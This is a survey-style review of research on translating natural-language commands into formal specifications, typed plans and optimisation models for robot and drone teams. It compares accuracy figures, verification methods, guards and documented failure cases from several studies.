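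Structural errors are easier to eliminate. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, restrict the translation model at each step to symbols that LTL's grammar permits. This leaves at most 20 options instead of more than 32,000, and every formula is well formed. They also stopped using a GPT model for lifting, partly because it tended to reword the sentence. In one example it dropped the word "eventually", which changes the formula.

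With 2,000 training examples, the system scored between 99.1 and 99.9 per cent on three older collections of robot commands. When the researchers trained it on two collections and tested it on the third, it scored 63.2, 41.1 and 21.2 per cent, depending on which one they left out. Unfamiliar commands can't explain the whole drop, because in the same experiment the system scored only 48 to 73 per cent on the collections it had trained on. The grammar did not prevent these mistakes, and none of the scores includes grounding in a robot's world.

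Newer general-purpose models do much better without special training. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, published these logical-equivalence scores in November 2026:

| Translator | Places and objects not known in advance | Unfamiliar formula patterns | Mine rover commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
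| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' small local model | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The rover test supplied all 36 of the rover's propositions, so the high scores suggest that current models can ground names well when given a short list. The test in the middle column uses only five propositions, all colours, but its formulas nest operators in ways that the small model's training data did not include, and even the best model got a quarter of them wrong.

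The small model answers multiple-choice questions instead of writing text. The questions include whether the robot must avoid a place and which place that is, and fixed rules assemble the formula from the answers. For the rover, the model takes about 1.3 seconds per command on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. That would suit drones that have lost their link to the cloud, although the commander would have to accept somewhat more errors.

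### Formulas for several robots

One long formula for a whole team is hard to write and hard to plan with. Xu and colleagues split it into levels. GPT-4 first breaks an instruction into a tree of tasks and marks which ones must come before others. A smaller model, Mistral-7B, then writes a short formula for each group of related tasks. For loading a dishwasher, the result is:

```
Whole job:    F(lower ∧ F upper)
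lower  =      F plates ∧ F mugs ∧ F utensils
upper  =      F(saucers ∧ F cups)
```

The robots fill the lower rack and then the upper one. They can load plates, mugs and utensils in any order, so the planner can divide these items among them, but they must load saucers before cups. At the lowest level, loading each item is a series of actions, such as picking up a plate and moving it to the rack.

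Xu and colleagues tested the system on 200 household instructions, each with one, two and four robots. They report higher success rates and lower costs than SMART-LLM, an older system that was also a baseline for FLEET and PIP-LLM. The formulas can contain more than ten propositions, while earlier translators typically handled fewer than five.

The tree stores the order of tasks only within the same group. Suppose the model groups a relief mission by village, with "photograph" and "drop supplies" under each one. The tree can require the drones to finish all of village A's tasks before starting village B's, but it can't require them to photograph both villages before dropping anything. To express that order, the model would have to group the tasks by job instead.

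Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, use LTL in nearly the opposite way. The mission's goals and rules are written as formulas, and a language model must produce subtasks that comply with them. This protects the rules from the model's mistakes, provided the formulas express them correctly. In a simulated emergency at a chemical plant, 40 robots handled 41 tasks in 11 minutes, with 140 inputs from the operator. The method's average success rate in their comparison was 96 per cent, against 76 per cent for the best competing method.

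LTL can describe what must happen, but not who is able to make it happen. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) translates natural language into alternating-time temporal logic, which can describe what agents are able to bring about. The formula ⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩ F at_base means that the drone has a strategy that will get it back to base whatever anyone else does. This is a claim about ability rather than an order, and a program called a model checker can test it against a model of the situation. A commander could use the model checker before launch to find out whether two drones can keep watching a road even if an opponent interferes.

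With several robots, the formula also has to specify whether they depend on each other. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" could mean that each rover can stay safe on its own, or that the rovers can stay safe by working together. The difference would matter if one rover lost its radio link. In the study, the correct response to such an ambiguous sentence is to write both formulas. GPT-5.4 got 85.6 per cent of all 218 test sentences right, but only 68 per cent of the 31 that required two formulas. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters did about as well, with 84.4 and 63 per cent.

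Scores in the study also depended heavily on the scoring method. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 matched the reference text 21.3 per cent of the time, but its score rose to 69.4 per cent when another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the meaning of the remaining formulas. In a sample chosen to include many disputed cases, Llama's judgements agreed with those of human experts 81.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4's judgements agreed with the experts' 56.9 per cent of the time, largely because it rejected harmless name changes, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged".

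Aruta and colleagues were right to accept those changes when testing translation, because the sentences didn't come with a fixed list of names. But on a real robot, software that defines only "discharged" would either reject the new name or treat it as a separate proposition, much as GPT-4o treated "prodcut3" as a new product.

### Asking for help when unsure

A translator that makes errors would be safer if it could ask for help when needed. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask. The system builds the formula one symbol at a time, prompting a language model at each step for the next operator or proposition.

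The system asks the model the same question several times and uses the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence. In one example, the order is to pick up a red box, and the five answers are "red box" twice, "red package", "green bottle" and one that breaks the naming rules. The system discards the invalid answer and merges "red package" with "red box" because they are similar enough. "Red box" then has a frequency of 0.75 and "green bottle" has 0.25.

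The next question is how low a frequency can be before the system may safely ignore an answer. It learns this from calibration data, a set of orders with known correct formulas:

1. For each calibration order, the researchers look up how often each of two language models gave the correct answer at every step, and record the lowest frequency.
2. They choose a target, such as 95 per cent of formulas correct. With 99 calibration orders, the threshold is then the highest frequency that the correct answers to at least 95 of them reached at every step.
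3. For a new order, the system keeps every answer that meets the threshold. If only one remains, the system adds it to the formula.
4. If more than one remains, the system puts the question to the second model and keeps only the answers that both sets contain.
5. If there is still more than one, the user chooses. If none of the remaining answers is correct, the user stops the translation.

In the example, a threshold of 0.3 would leave only "red box". Lowering it to 0.2 would also keep "green bottle", and the second model would then be needed.

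The system guarantees that the formula will be correct with at least the chosen probability, if new orders come from the same distribution as the calibration orders and users answer correctly when asked. In the experiments, it reached 99 per cent success with a user help rate of 0.378 per cent. In one comparison, the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5 to 4 per cent.

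The guarantee holds on average across all orders, but not for each kind of order. Suppose that 90 per cent of orders are simple patrols and the rest are complicated rescues. If the system translates 99 per cent of the patrols correctly but only 59 per cent of the rescues, its overall rate is still 95 per cent. A commander who mainly orders rescues would get correct translations much less often than that.

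If real orders differ from the calibration data, the guarantee no longer applies, and the procedure does not warn the user. This is dangerous when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the set then contains only that answer and the system accepts it without asking for help. Calibration accounts for such mistakes only at the rate they occurred in the calibration orders. New slang, unfamiliar place names or longer sentences could make them more common, and the first orders in a new conflict may well contain all three. Sundarsingh and colleagues report that the system still performed strongly on orders unlike the calibration data, which is encouraging, but they tested only some of the ways orders could differ.

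The guarantee also depends on what the people who prepared the calibration data considered correct. If they translated "before" with the loose formula, the system could meet its 99 per cent target while regularly letting robots visit B first.

### Checking a plan against a separately written formula

*As You Wish*, by Zuzuárregui and Carpin, describes a system from the University of California, Merced, that plans missions for farm robots and needs no calibration data. The system derives both a plan and an LTL formula from the same order, so that software can check one against the other. Its models date from 2025.

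One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan, and another writes the formula. They can't see each other's work, and at first the system compares only how many tasks each has found. When the researchers let them share more, even trivial information biased the results.

Software then generates example missions that satisfy the formula. GPT-5, acting as an arbiter, compares these examples with the original order. If it rejects them, Claude rewrites the formula. If it accepts them, the model checker SPIN tests whether the plan can ever violate the formula. If it can, the system treats the plan as wrong and has Claude rewrite the plan. The system allows ten retries per mission.

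The researchers tested 14 missions five times each, and the system succeeded in 63 of the 70 attempts. It completed 24 of 25 attempts with explicit wording and all 20 with missions from farmers, but only 19 of 25 with vaguer wording, such as "low" instead of a temperature. The checks found 16 conflicts, and the system resolved 10 by itself. In one case, the order was to take two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings in total or two for each tree. The arbiter rejected the first formula, and Claude wrote another.

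This is useful evidence that separate extraction catches mistakes, but it doesn't show how many get through. An attempt counted as a success only if the mission passed every check and matched the user's intent, so the results don't separate missions that failed a check from missions that passed every check but were still wrong. The second group matters more because a robot would carry out those missions.

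If both extractions share a misreading, SPIN will still report success, because it checks the plan only against the formula. A solver's report of an optimal plan has the same limit. The two copies of Claude are the same model reading the same sentence, so their errors are probably far from independent. Suppose each misreads 10 per cent of orders. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same order only 1 per cent of the time, and even then they might misread it differently. In the worst case, they would make the same mistakes on the same 10 per cent, and comparing their extractions would catch none of them.

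The arbiter helps because it comes from a different company and checks examples instead of the formula. But it works from the same order, so it may misinterpret the same confusing phrase. It also gets only a few examples. With the loose formula for "visit A before B", the software might give it only A, B, which looks right. It would need B, A, B to detect the problem.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin also restrict their formulas to a version of LTL without "always", so that software can confirm success after a finite number of steps. Engineers can still write the hospital rule as "not in the zone until every drone is home", but the model has to include that rule when it generates the formula.

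One farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field that measured only about 285 by 275 feet. The system had those measurements but still planned a mission that would have taken the robot outside the field. This appears to be one of the orders that received a perfect score. Both copies of Claude read the words correctly but left out a limit that the farmer took for granted, so the plan and the formula agreed. Zuzuárregui and Carpin suggest verifying such limits separately on every mission. A guard could do this with the field's GPS boundary, which doesn't depend on how anyone reads the order.

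## Twenty simulated robots commanded through typed plans

Tuzov and colleagues at Innopolis University in Russia built several guards into a system for commanding twenty simulated wheeled robots. In November 2026 they published a detailed record of what the guards changed and failed to catch. The system's language model writes a typed plan that names robots and destinations directly, so ordinary software can inspect it more easily than a formula or a set of equations.

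### From command to completion report

An operator types a command such as "Move cargo from Security to Admin", where Security and Admin are places on the map. The model can look up the robots' positions and the state of their tasks, and it returns a short reply and a plan. In simplified form, a correct plan might be:

```
sequence
    move robot 7 to Security
    move robot 7 to Admin
```

The format has four actions: move a set of robots to a set of goals, assemble a formation, disband one, and stay idle. An idle action can include a reason for referring the command back to a person. The containers "sequence" and "parallel" combine actions and can nest inside each other.

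Software checks reject plans with unknown actions or missing fields and correct certain mistakes in the assignments and goals. A conventional planner then coordinates the robots' paths, and each robot's navigation software steers it along its path.

A separate evaluator samples the robots' positions five times a second. It marks a visit complete when a robot comes within 1.5 metres of the target. For a cargo task, it records the first robot it detects at the pickup and waits for that robot to appear at the drop-off, but doesn't check whether the robot loaded anything.

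Tuzov and colleagues ask four separate questions about a plan:

- Structure: does it use only permitted actions and fields?
- Meaning: do its assignments and goals match the command?
- Geometry: can the robots or formation get through the space?
- Completion: did the required events happen?

A plan that moves robot 7 to Admin and then to Security has a valid structure and a feasible route but takes the cargo in the wrong direction. *AeroEval* (2026), which describes a system for checking drone programs, makes a similar distinction, since a program can pass the system's checks on syntax, available commands and intent without producing the required physical behaviour.

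The evaluator can test completion independently because the researchers gave it a list of tasks for each mission. A commander's new order wouldn't come with such a list, so someone or something would have to write one and could misread the order.

### What the benchmark tested

The offline benchmark, in which no robots moved, has 44 commands in 12 categories, including navigation, formations and commands that the model should refer back to a person. Each model received every command five times and gave 220 responses. A response passed if its structure was valid and it met a few requirements specific to that command.

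Without a response schema (a machine-readable description of the required format), five models running on a local computer passed 70.0 to 87.3 per cent of the time. Four hosted models passed 89.5 to 93.2 per cent of the time, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did best. None of the nine is among the strongest models of late 2026.

The local models failed in 259 of 1,100 responses. Errors in formation details accounted for 82 failures and errors in the plan's structure for 81. In 34 cases, the software couldn't read the plan. It recorded only one failure for naming the wrong robots, but may have missed others because it assigned each failed response a single category.

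Identifying the right robot is much harder by voice. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on synthetic speech in 11 accents. The model had to choose from 13 actions and nine drones or groups, or answer "unknown". In clean audio it chose the right action 91.5 per cent of the time but the right drone or group only 75.4 per cent, even with instructions for correcting words that sound alike. It got both right 70.5 per cent of the time in clean audio and 62.9 per cent with background noise.

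A second attempt would often correct a failure by Qwen3.5-4B but rarely one by Gemma 3 12B, provided the software could detect the failure. The two models had similar pass rates in Tuzov and colleagues' benchmark, at 70.0 and 71.4 per cent. But Gemma failed 12 of the 44 commands all five times and passed nearly every attempt at the rest, whereas Qwen failed only three commands every time.

A plan can also pass without being checked against important parts of the command. One command gives explicit coordinates, but the benchmark checks only that the plan names the right robots and has the right number of distinct goals, so a plan that sent every robot to the wrong place could pass. For another command, the benchmark counts the steps and looks for an idle action, but doesn't check the navigation steps the operator asked for. The pass rates therefore combine results from structural tests and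 partial tests of meaning, and the share of plans that did everything the command required could be lower.

### Does a response schema help?

Without a schema, the benchmark's software extracts a plan from whatever text the model writes. With one, the software running the model typically blocks any token (a word or part of a word) that would break the format. This ought to help, but the results were mixed:

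| Model | Passed without schema | Passed with schema |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, local | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, local | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, local | 87.3% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, hosted | 90.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hosted | 89.5% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, hosted | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, hosted | 93.2% | 95.0% |

Tuzov and colleagues don't explain why the local Qwen3.5-9B did so much worse with the schema. It failed 34 of the 44 commands on all five attempts with the schema, compared with two commands without it. This looks more like a systematic fault than a general loss of reliability.

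The model may have reached its output limit before it finished answering. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on testing and running such models, describes an experiment in which a model appeared to score only 27 per cent in one format because it was cut off while still reasoning. The effect of the format disappeared once the researchers turned the reasoning mode off. In the robot benchmark, the output limit was 2,048 tokens for local models and 8,192 for hosted ones. The hosted Qwen3.5-9B fell less than the local version, which is consistent with this explanation, but the two versions also ran on different software.

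Another possibility is that the schema stopped the model from working through the problem before writing the plan. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that blocking invalid tokens does no harm in itself. Suppose the correct answer fits the format. Then:

```
P(correct, with blocking) = P(correct, without blocking) / (Z1 * Z2 * ... * ZT)
```

Z1 is the share of probability the model gives to permitted tokens at the first step of the correct answer, Z2 the share at the second step, and so on. None of these shares can exceed 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability of the correct answer.

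The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, but a schema that covers the whole response can change the reasoning. On a simple letter puzzle, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77 per cent when it had to reason inside the required format and 91.6 per cent when it reasoned freely and a second model formatted the answer. Qwen3.5-4B showed a similar gap on the puzzle, but the schema improved its score in the robot benchmark. The saved responses are available, so someone could at least check whether the failed plans were cut short.

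In other tests, the effect varied greatly between models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, enforcing a format lowered three models' scores on school maths problems by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 percentage points. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that enforcement raised one model's accuracy from 0 to 75 per cent but cut the first-attempt accuracy of another, Hermes-4-405B, from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent. A team building a drone interface would therefore need to test its own model on its own software, with and without the schema.

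Even a schema that works perfectly guarantees only the format. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn requests into calendar entries. Every entry had a valid format whether or not the software enforced it, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5 to 48.0 per cent. In one case, the model entered a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes. The same mistake in a drone's loiter time would also pass a format check, and comparable errors occur in optimisation models.

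Larger models also produce valid output with wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid output more than 84 per cent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 per cent of the values right. Enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of three of them, including GPT-5.4, by at most 3.3 percentage points.

### An extra robot at the pickup

Tuzov and colleagues also ran whole missions in simulation. The smaller mission had four places to visit and one load to carry. In five of the 13 language-model runs that the paper analyses, the model assigned an extra robot to a pickup that already had a carrier. Each assignment was valid under the plan format, so it passed the structural check.

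In three of these runs the extra robot did no apparent harm, and the mission still succeeded. In the other two, a guard removed it. The guard keeps the robot that continues to the drop-off and cancels the other robot's trip to the pickup. The researchers added the guard after two earlier runs stalled with four of the five tasks complete.

The evaluator's rule could explain how an extra robot stalls a mission. If the extra robot reaches the pickup first, the evaluator marks the task complete only when that same robot reaches the drop-off. The task would then stay open even if the proper carrier visited both places. The recordings of the two stalled runs are missing from the public archive, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

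A different design leaves the choice of robots to conventional software. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026), the model lists subtasks without assigning them. Software checks that every action and map region exists, and returns rejected subtasks to the model with reasons. A linear program then assigns at most one ground robot to each subtask. This limit would prevent the extra assignment unless the model listed the same pickup twice.

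### When a guard's change stays within the order

The larger mission had six places to visit and three loads, two of which had the same drop-off point. Two robots can't occupy one point, so another guard moved their goals apart. In one run, it changed them as follows:

```
Original goal for both robots    (-29.65, -2.85)
New goal for robot 3             (-28.90, -2.85)
New goal for robot 16            (-30.40, -2.85)
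```

Each new goal is 0.75 metres from the original. The task allowed any position within 1.5 metres, so both robots could still complete it. The two recorded runs before this guard was added each completed eight of the nine tasks, and the three runs with it completed all nine. Other parts of the software had also changed, so the guard may not account for all of the improvement.

In a formation test, a similar change made the order fail. The planner replaced a blocked goal with a free spot nearby. The formation software required each robot to be within 0.5 metres of its position, but robot 3 was 1.97 metres away, so the software did not proceed. The part of the system carrying out the plan detected this only when that step timed out.

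A guard's change therefore stays within the order if the new plan still meets every requirement of the original command. Software can test this for the drop-off because the task has an explicit tolerance. The command "Take it to Admin" doesn't include one, so engineers have to decide how far from the centre of Admin a robot can stop.

The rule against extra carriers is harder to judge. Suppose a commander orders robots 3 and 7 to Security and tells robot 7 to take the cargo on to Admin. This looks like a duplicate pickup, so the guard could cancel robot 3's trip, even though the commander may want robot 3 to keep watch at Security. The guard checks only the plan, which doesn't include the reason for sending robot 3.

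Refusing a plan is often safer than changing it. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) uses both methods for a single simulated drone. Its guard changes a planned altitude outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value, but blocks any movement that would take the drone outside its permitted area and requests a new plan from the model.

Adjusting the altitude avoids an interruption, but it can defeat the purpose of the command. If an operator ordered the drone to 150 metres to clear a 130-metre mast and the limit was 120 metres, the adjusted plan would send it towards the mast. A refusal would at least show that the order conflicted with the limit.

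### A column that became a line abreast

In one interactive session, an operator asked for a column, in which robots follow one behind another. The model gave the correct positions for three followers. The operator then had robot 0 brought to the required place and asked for a column again, but this time the model put the followers beside the leader. The positions are in metres relative to the leader:

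```
                 Forward or back       Left or right
First request    -1.5, -3.0, -4.5      0, 0, 0
Second request    0, 0, 0              1.5, -1.5, 3.0
```

The second plan had the right fields and the right number of positions, so it passed the structural check. The robots assembled as planned, in a line abreast measuring 4.5 metres between the centres of the outer robots. The system treated the formation as active and stable.

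The mistake showed only when the operator told the formation to move. The planner rejected the route because it found no path wide enough for its estimate of the formation's size. On open ground, the robots might have set off in the wrong shape without any error message, so geometric checks can't be relied on to catch a plan that differs from what the operator meant.

A simple check that every left-or-right position in a column is close to zero would catch this mistake. But engineers would need a similar check for every named formation. Reading the plan back to the operator as "four robots side by side" would be a more general safeguard.

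### A report that everyone had arrived

In another formation session, the path planner reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0, which the operator had asked to move, was still at its starting position. The planner had revised its plan and dropped robot 0 from the group whose arrival it was checking, so the report was correct only for the remaining robots.

The system eventually recorded the mission as unsuccessful, so the false impression came from one component. But an operator who saw only the arrival message could have sent the team on without one of its robots. Communications failures would make this more likely in the field, where an operator may have no other way to tell where a robot is.

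Tuzov and colleagues recommend reporting four groups separately: the robots the operator requested, those in the plan, those the planner skipped and those that arrived. For an order to move robots 0, 1, 2 and 3, the report might be:

```
Requested    0, 1, 2, 3
Planned      1, 2, 3
Skipped      0
Arrived      1, 2, 3
```

This would have exposed the missing robot immediately. The report also needs to include any goals that changed, because a robot can arrive somewhere other than where the operator sent it. However, the "requested" line is accurate only if the first translation is. If the model had left robot 0 out of that translation and the software had taken its list from there, all the lines would have matched.

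### The 18 successful runs

The paper's main simulation results cover 18 runs, all of which completed every task. In five of them, a script assigned the robots without a language model. The other 13 used hosted Qwen models:

| Plans written by | Mission | Successful runs | Average time in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 5 tasks | 5 of 5 | 203.5 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 tasks | 5 of 5 | 252.2 s |
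| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5 tasks | 5 of 5 | 260.0 s |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 9 tasks | 3 of 3 | 587.7 s |

The researchers selected the runs partly by their results, so this isn't a 100 per cent success rate. The larger model originally completed the smaller mission in three of its five runs. The researchers then added the guard against extra carriers, repeated the two incomplete runs and replaced them with the successful repeats. They disclose this and don't claim an overall completion rate. With the original runs, the count would be 16 successes out of 18, but that figure would still mix different models, missions and software versions.

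The smaller model completed all five of its runs, although it scored slightly lower than the larger one on the offline benchmark. Five runs are too few to rank the models, but a small lead on the benchmark is weak evidence that a model will complete more missions. The researchers didn't run the benchmark's plans on robots, so nobody knows how often a plan that passes the benchmark would succeed in a mission.

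The missions were also easier to define than many military orders. Each task was a visit or a delivery between marked places, and the evaluator didn't check for collisions. The paper's strongest evidence is its record of individual failures, which shows that these mistakes can happen but not how often.

### Behaviour trees in CommandSwarm

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, May 2026) turns commands into behaviour trees for a whole swarm. A behaviour tree can test conditions and try an alternative if an action fails. The system accepts speech or text in several languages and translates it into English. If a safety filter doesn't then reject the command, a language model writes the tree using a list of permitted actions and conditions.

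Before the swarm acts, a parser (software that reads the tree's structure) checks the tree against the same list. If the tree contains an unknown action or has a faulty structure, the parser rejects it and returns an error without trying to repair it. This avoids the risk of changing what the operator meant, but the operator may have to repeat or rephrase more commands.

Majeed and Majid first compared eleven small open models on five commands, then tested the best three on 50 more. They chose Falcon3-Instruct-10B for further training on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees. The parser accepted these shares of its output on the 50 commands:

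| Worked examples in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

The training made a large difference when the prompt had no examples, but two examples without training worked better than training alone. With both, the parser rejected only one tree in 50.

Majeed and Majid point out that a tree can parse without being correct. One of their test commands tells the robots to wander until they detect a target, then approach it and turn red to signal success. A tree that turned the robots red before they approached the target would use only permitted actions, and the parser would accept it. The operator would then see a success signal from robots that hadn't reached the target.

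The study's other measures don't show how many accepted trees were correct, because they compare the text of each tree with a reference answer, and a tree with two actions in the wrong order could still score well. The 98 per cent figure measures only structure, so it is narrower than the pass rates of Tuzov and colleagues, whose benchmark also checked some of what each command required. Majeed and Majid plan to score trees by running them in a simulator, and to develop software that checks them against the operator's intent. They didn't test how well the safety filter recognises dangerous commands.

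## Optimisation models that run but solve the wrong problem

Most studies of robot teams report whether a mission succeeded in simulation or whether a plan had a valid format, but they seldom count semantic errors. Researchers who turn text into optimisation models for business do count them. Their systems, like the factory scheduler, write equations and solver code.

The test problems come from business, industry and textbooks, not from robotics or the military. In one from NL4Opt, a widely used collection, a fishery can move its catch by sled dog or by truck. The task is to move the most fish within a budget, using fewer sled-dog trips than truck trips. The text gives every number the model needs, including the budget and the cost and capacity of each trip, and the researchers know the best answer.

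A commander's order usually leaves out some of the numbers and depends on a map, and nobody has worked out the answer in advance. Error rates from this research therefore don't predict those for drone missions. Missing information would probably make orders harder to translate, while a system that handles only a few familiar missions could be more reliable. The kinds of error should carry over much better, because a model can drop a constraint or reverse an inequality whether the equations describe trucks or drones.

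### Kinds of error

Suppose a commander orders, "Deliver at least 32 kg of medicine to each of villages A and B, carry no more than 5 kg per flight, and finish as soon as possible." Let d[A] be the kilograms delivered to village A and n[A] the number of flights there, with d[B] and n[B] defined the same way for village B.

| Error | Correct | Wrong | What the solver may plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | d[A] <= 5 n[A], and the same for B | (nothing) | No flights at all |
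| Wrong direction | d[B] >= 32 | d[B] <= 32 | No medicine for B |
| Wrong bound | d[A] <= 5 n[A] | d[A] <= 50 n[A] | All 32 kg for A on one flight |
| Wrong aggregation | d[A] >= 32 and d[B] >= 32 | d[A] + d[B] >= 64 | Everything to the nearer village |
| Wrong objective | Minimise the time of the last delivery | Minimise the drones' total flying time | One drone makes all 14 flights |
| Wrong variable type | n[A] is a whole number | n[A] can be a fraction | 6.4 flights to A |

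*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides such errors into 83 types. Of these, 18 concern the objective, 18 the variables and 31 the constraints. The other 16 are implementation errors, in which the code departs from the equations, for example by applying a correct constraint to village A but not to village B.

Errors such as wrongly encoded precedence, missing starting or final conditions, and hard constraints softened into cost terms would matter particularly to robot teams. If a ban on flying over the hospital became a cost term, for example, the planner could send a drone over it when the detour was long enough.

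### How often they occur

Li and colleagues gave 484 problems to 13 language models, and experts in operations research inspected all 6,292 results. One result can contain several errors:

| Where the error was | Results affected | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 1,126 | 17.9% |
| Implementation | 675 | 10.7% |
| Constraints | 571 | 9.1% |
| Objective | 92 | 1.5% |
| Anywhere | 2,084 | 33.1% |

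One small model, Qwen3-4B, accounts for 397 of the 675 implementation errors. Kimi-K2.5 had the lowest error rate, with errors in 14.9 per cent of its results. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because these models would make too few errors on such easy problems to study, although they can still fail on harder ones. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often the best current models go wrong.

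*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on missing constraints and reports that they make up 37.3 per cent of errors on NL4Opt and 20.0 per cent on the harder Mamo ComplexLP. It doesn't fully break down the other kinds of error, so its figures can't be combined with those from OptArgus.

Their main example shows how a model can miss a constraint that the text never states. The task is to find how much water can flow from the first of nine reservoirs to the last, given the capacities of the canals between them. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the capacity limits but omitted the constraint that the water entering an intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it. It included this constraint once the researchers had it identify the task as a "maximum flow" problem.

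Drone routes need similar constraints. For instance, if a drone flies to a site, its next leg has to start from that site, and no commander would bother to say so. Engineers can write routine constraints like this in advance. It is harder to make sure the optimisation model includes a limit that applies only to today's mission, because that limit appears only in the order.

### Why the solver doesn't notice

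A solver can detect code that won't run and constraints that contradict each other. But each faulty version of the medicine delivery has at least one plan that satisfies its constraints, so the solver finds the best one and reports success.

Leaving out a constraint can make the result look better. Every plan that was acceptable before remains acceptable, and new ones may be added, so the best score can only improve or stay the same. Without the 5 kg limit linking medicine to flights, the calculated delivery time is zero.

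When the solver reports that no plan exists, the model may have made a semantic error, such as reversing an inequality so that it contradicts another constraint, or it may have correctly translated an impossible order. If the system has the model revise its code until the solver returns a plan, the model could therefore remove a limit the commander cared about.

*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of revision on IndustryOR, a collection of industrial problems. After three rounds, a language model had corrected 66.7 per cent of the programs that crashed or had no feasible plan, but only 21.4 per cent of those that ran but were wrong. The second figure may rest on very few cases, because the paper's other IndustryOR scores are consistent with a set of only 42 problems.

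Checking a model's objective value against a known correct answer would catch some errors but miss many others. In the OptArgus study, 4,788 results gave the correct objective value, but 580 of them (12.1 per cent) still contained an error. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to reference models and proved that 10,781 of the changes altered the problem. Comparing optimal objective values would have missed 43.8 per cent of these changes, and 53.5 per cent of those that deleted a constraint.

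Removing a constraint may not change the best score, as with a deadline that has plenty of slack. If the fastest route already avoids the hospital, a specification that omits the rule to avoid it still gives the right plan, but it could fail when the drones start from somewhere else.

### Translating the equations back into words

Opt-Verifier checks both the equations and the solution, using a separate prompt for each step:

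1. The model reads the text and describes the type of problem and the constraints it should have, including unstated ones.
2. It writes the equations, using this description as a guide.
3. It translates the equations back into a description of the same kind and compares the two.
4. The solver finds a solution. The model explains it in ordinary language and looks for contradictions with the original text.
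5. The model revises the equations to deal with any problems it found.

Step 4 can expose errors that are hard to see in the equations. In a warehouse problem, the solution marked two warehouses as closed but still had them supplying customers, because a constraint linking the two decisions was missing. The same kind of constraint is missing in the example where medicine is delivered with no flights.

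With GPT-4o-mini, the method raised the share of correct answers from 64.6 to 96.5 per cent on NL4Opt, from 27.9 to 66.7 per cent on Mamo ComplexLP and from 24.0 to 45.0 per cent on IndustryOR. It scored 86.0 per cent on a corrected version of NL4Opt, so mistakes in the original seem to have affected the result. In all these tests, an answer counted as correct if its objective value matched the reference, so a model with semantic errors could still pass.

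Liu and colleagues also tested the checks on errors that models had actually made. Comparing the descriptions caught 67 per cent of constraint errors and 83 per cent of variable errors. Examining the solution caught 79 per cent and 95 per cent respectively. Constraint errors may be harder to catch because both checks start from the model's own reading of the text. If the model overlooks the hospital rule in step 1, the two descriptions can match even though both omit it.

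False alarms are another problem. Zhang and colleagues ran their own version of Opt-Verifier on results from older Qwen2.5 models. Its comparison of descriptions flagged 4,576 of the 7,867 results whose equations and code agreed, and they report this as a false positive rate of 58.2 per cent. That rate is too high because it counts every warning as false, although Opt-Verifier looks for departures from the text and 3,279 of the 7,867 results had wrong answers. Even if it flagged all 3,279, it must also have flagged about 1,300 of the 4,588 results with right answers, or 28 per cent. Some of these may have contained hidden errors, but an operator who gets this many warnings may still start to ignore them.

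### Letting the solver set the questions

Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues (2026), in *VERISIMPL*, reason that a language model may struggle to judge a whole optimisation problem but can answer small questions about concrete numbers. Their system uses the solver to produce those questions:

1. The model writes up to ten programs for the same text.
2. For each constraint in a program, the solver looks for three plans: one that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, one exactly at the limit and one that breaks it. The other constraints stay in force.
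3. The model reads the original text and judges whether each plan is allowed. If the constraint is right, the answers should be yes, yes and no.
4. The solver finds the program's best plan. The system hides one value at a time and asks the model to work it out from the others, then hides all of them and asks for the full solution.
5. The system chooses the program whose results agree most often with the model's answers.

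In an example about a timber company, a faulty program divides the storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000, which limits the inventory to 20. The solver produces inventories of 19, 20 and 21, the last of which violates this limit. The language model can determine from the text that all three are allowed, so the program fails the check. The program also counts the storage cost several times. When the language model is given every quantity except the profit, it calculates a different profit from the program's.

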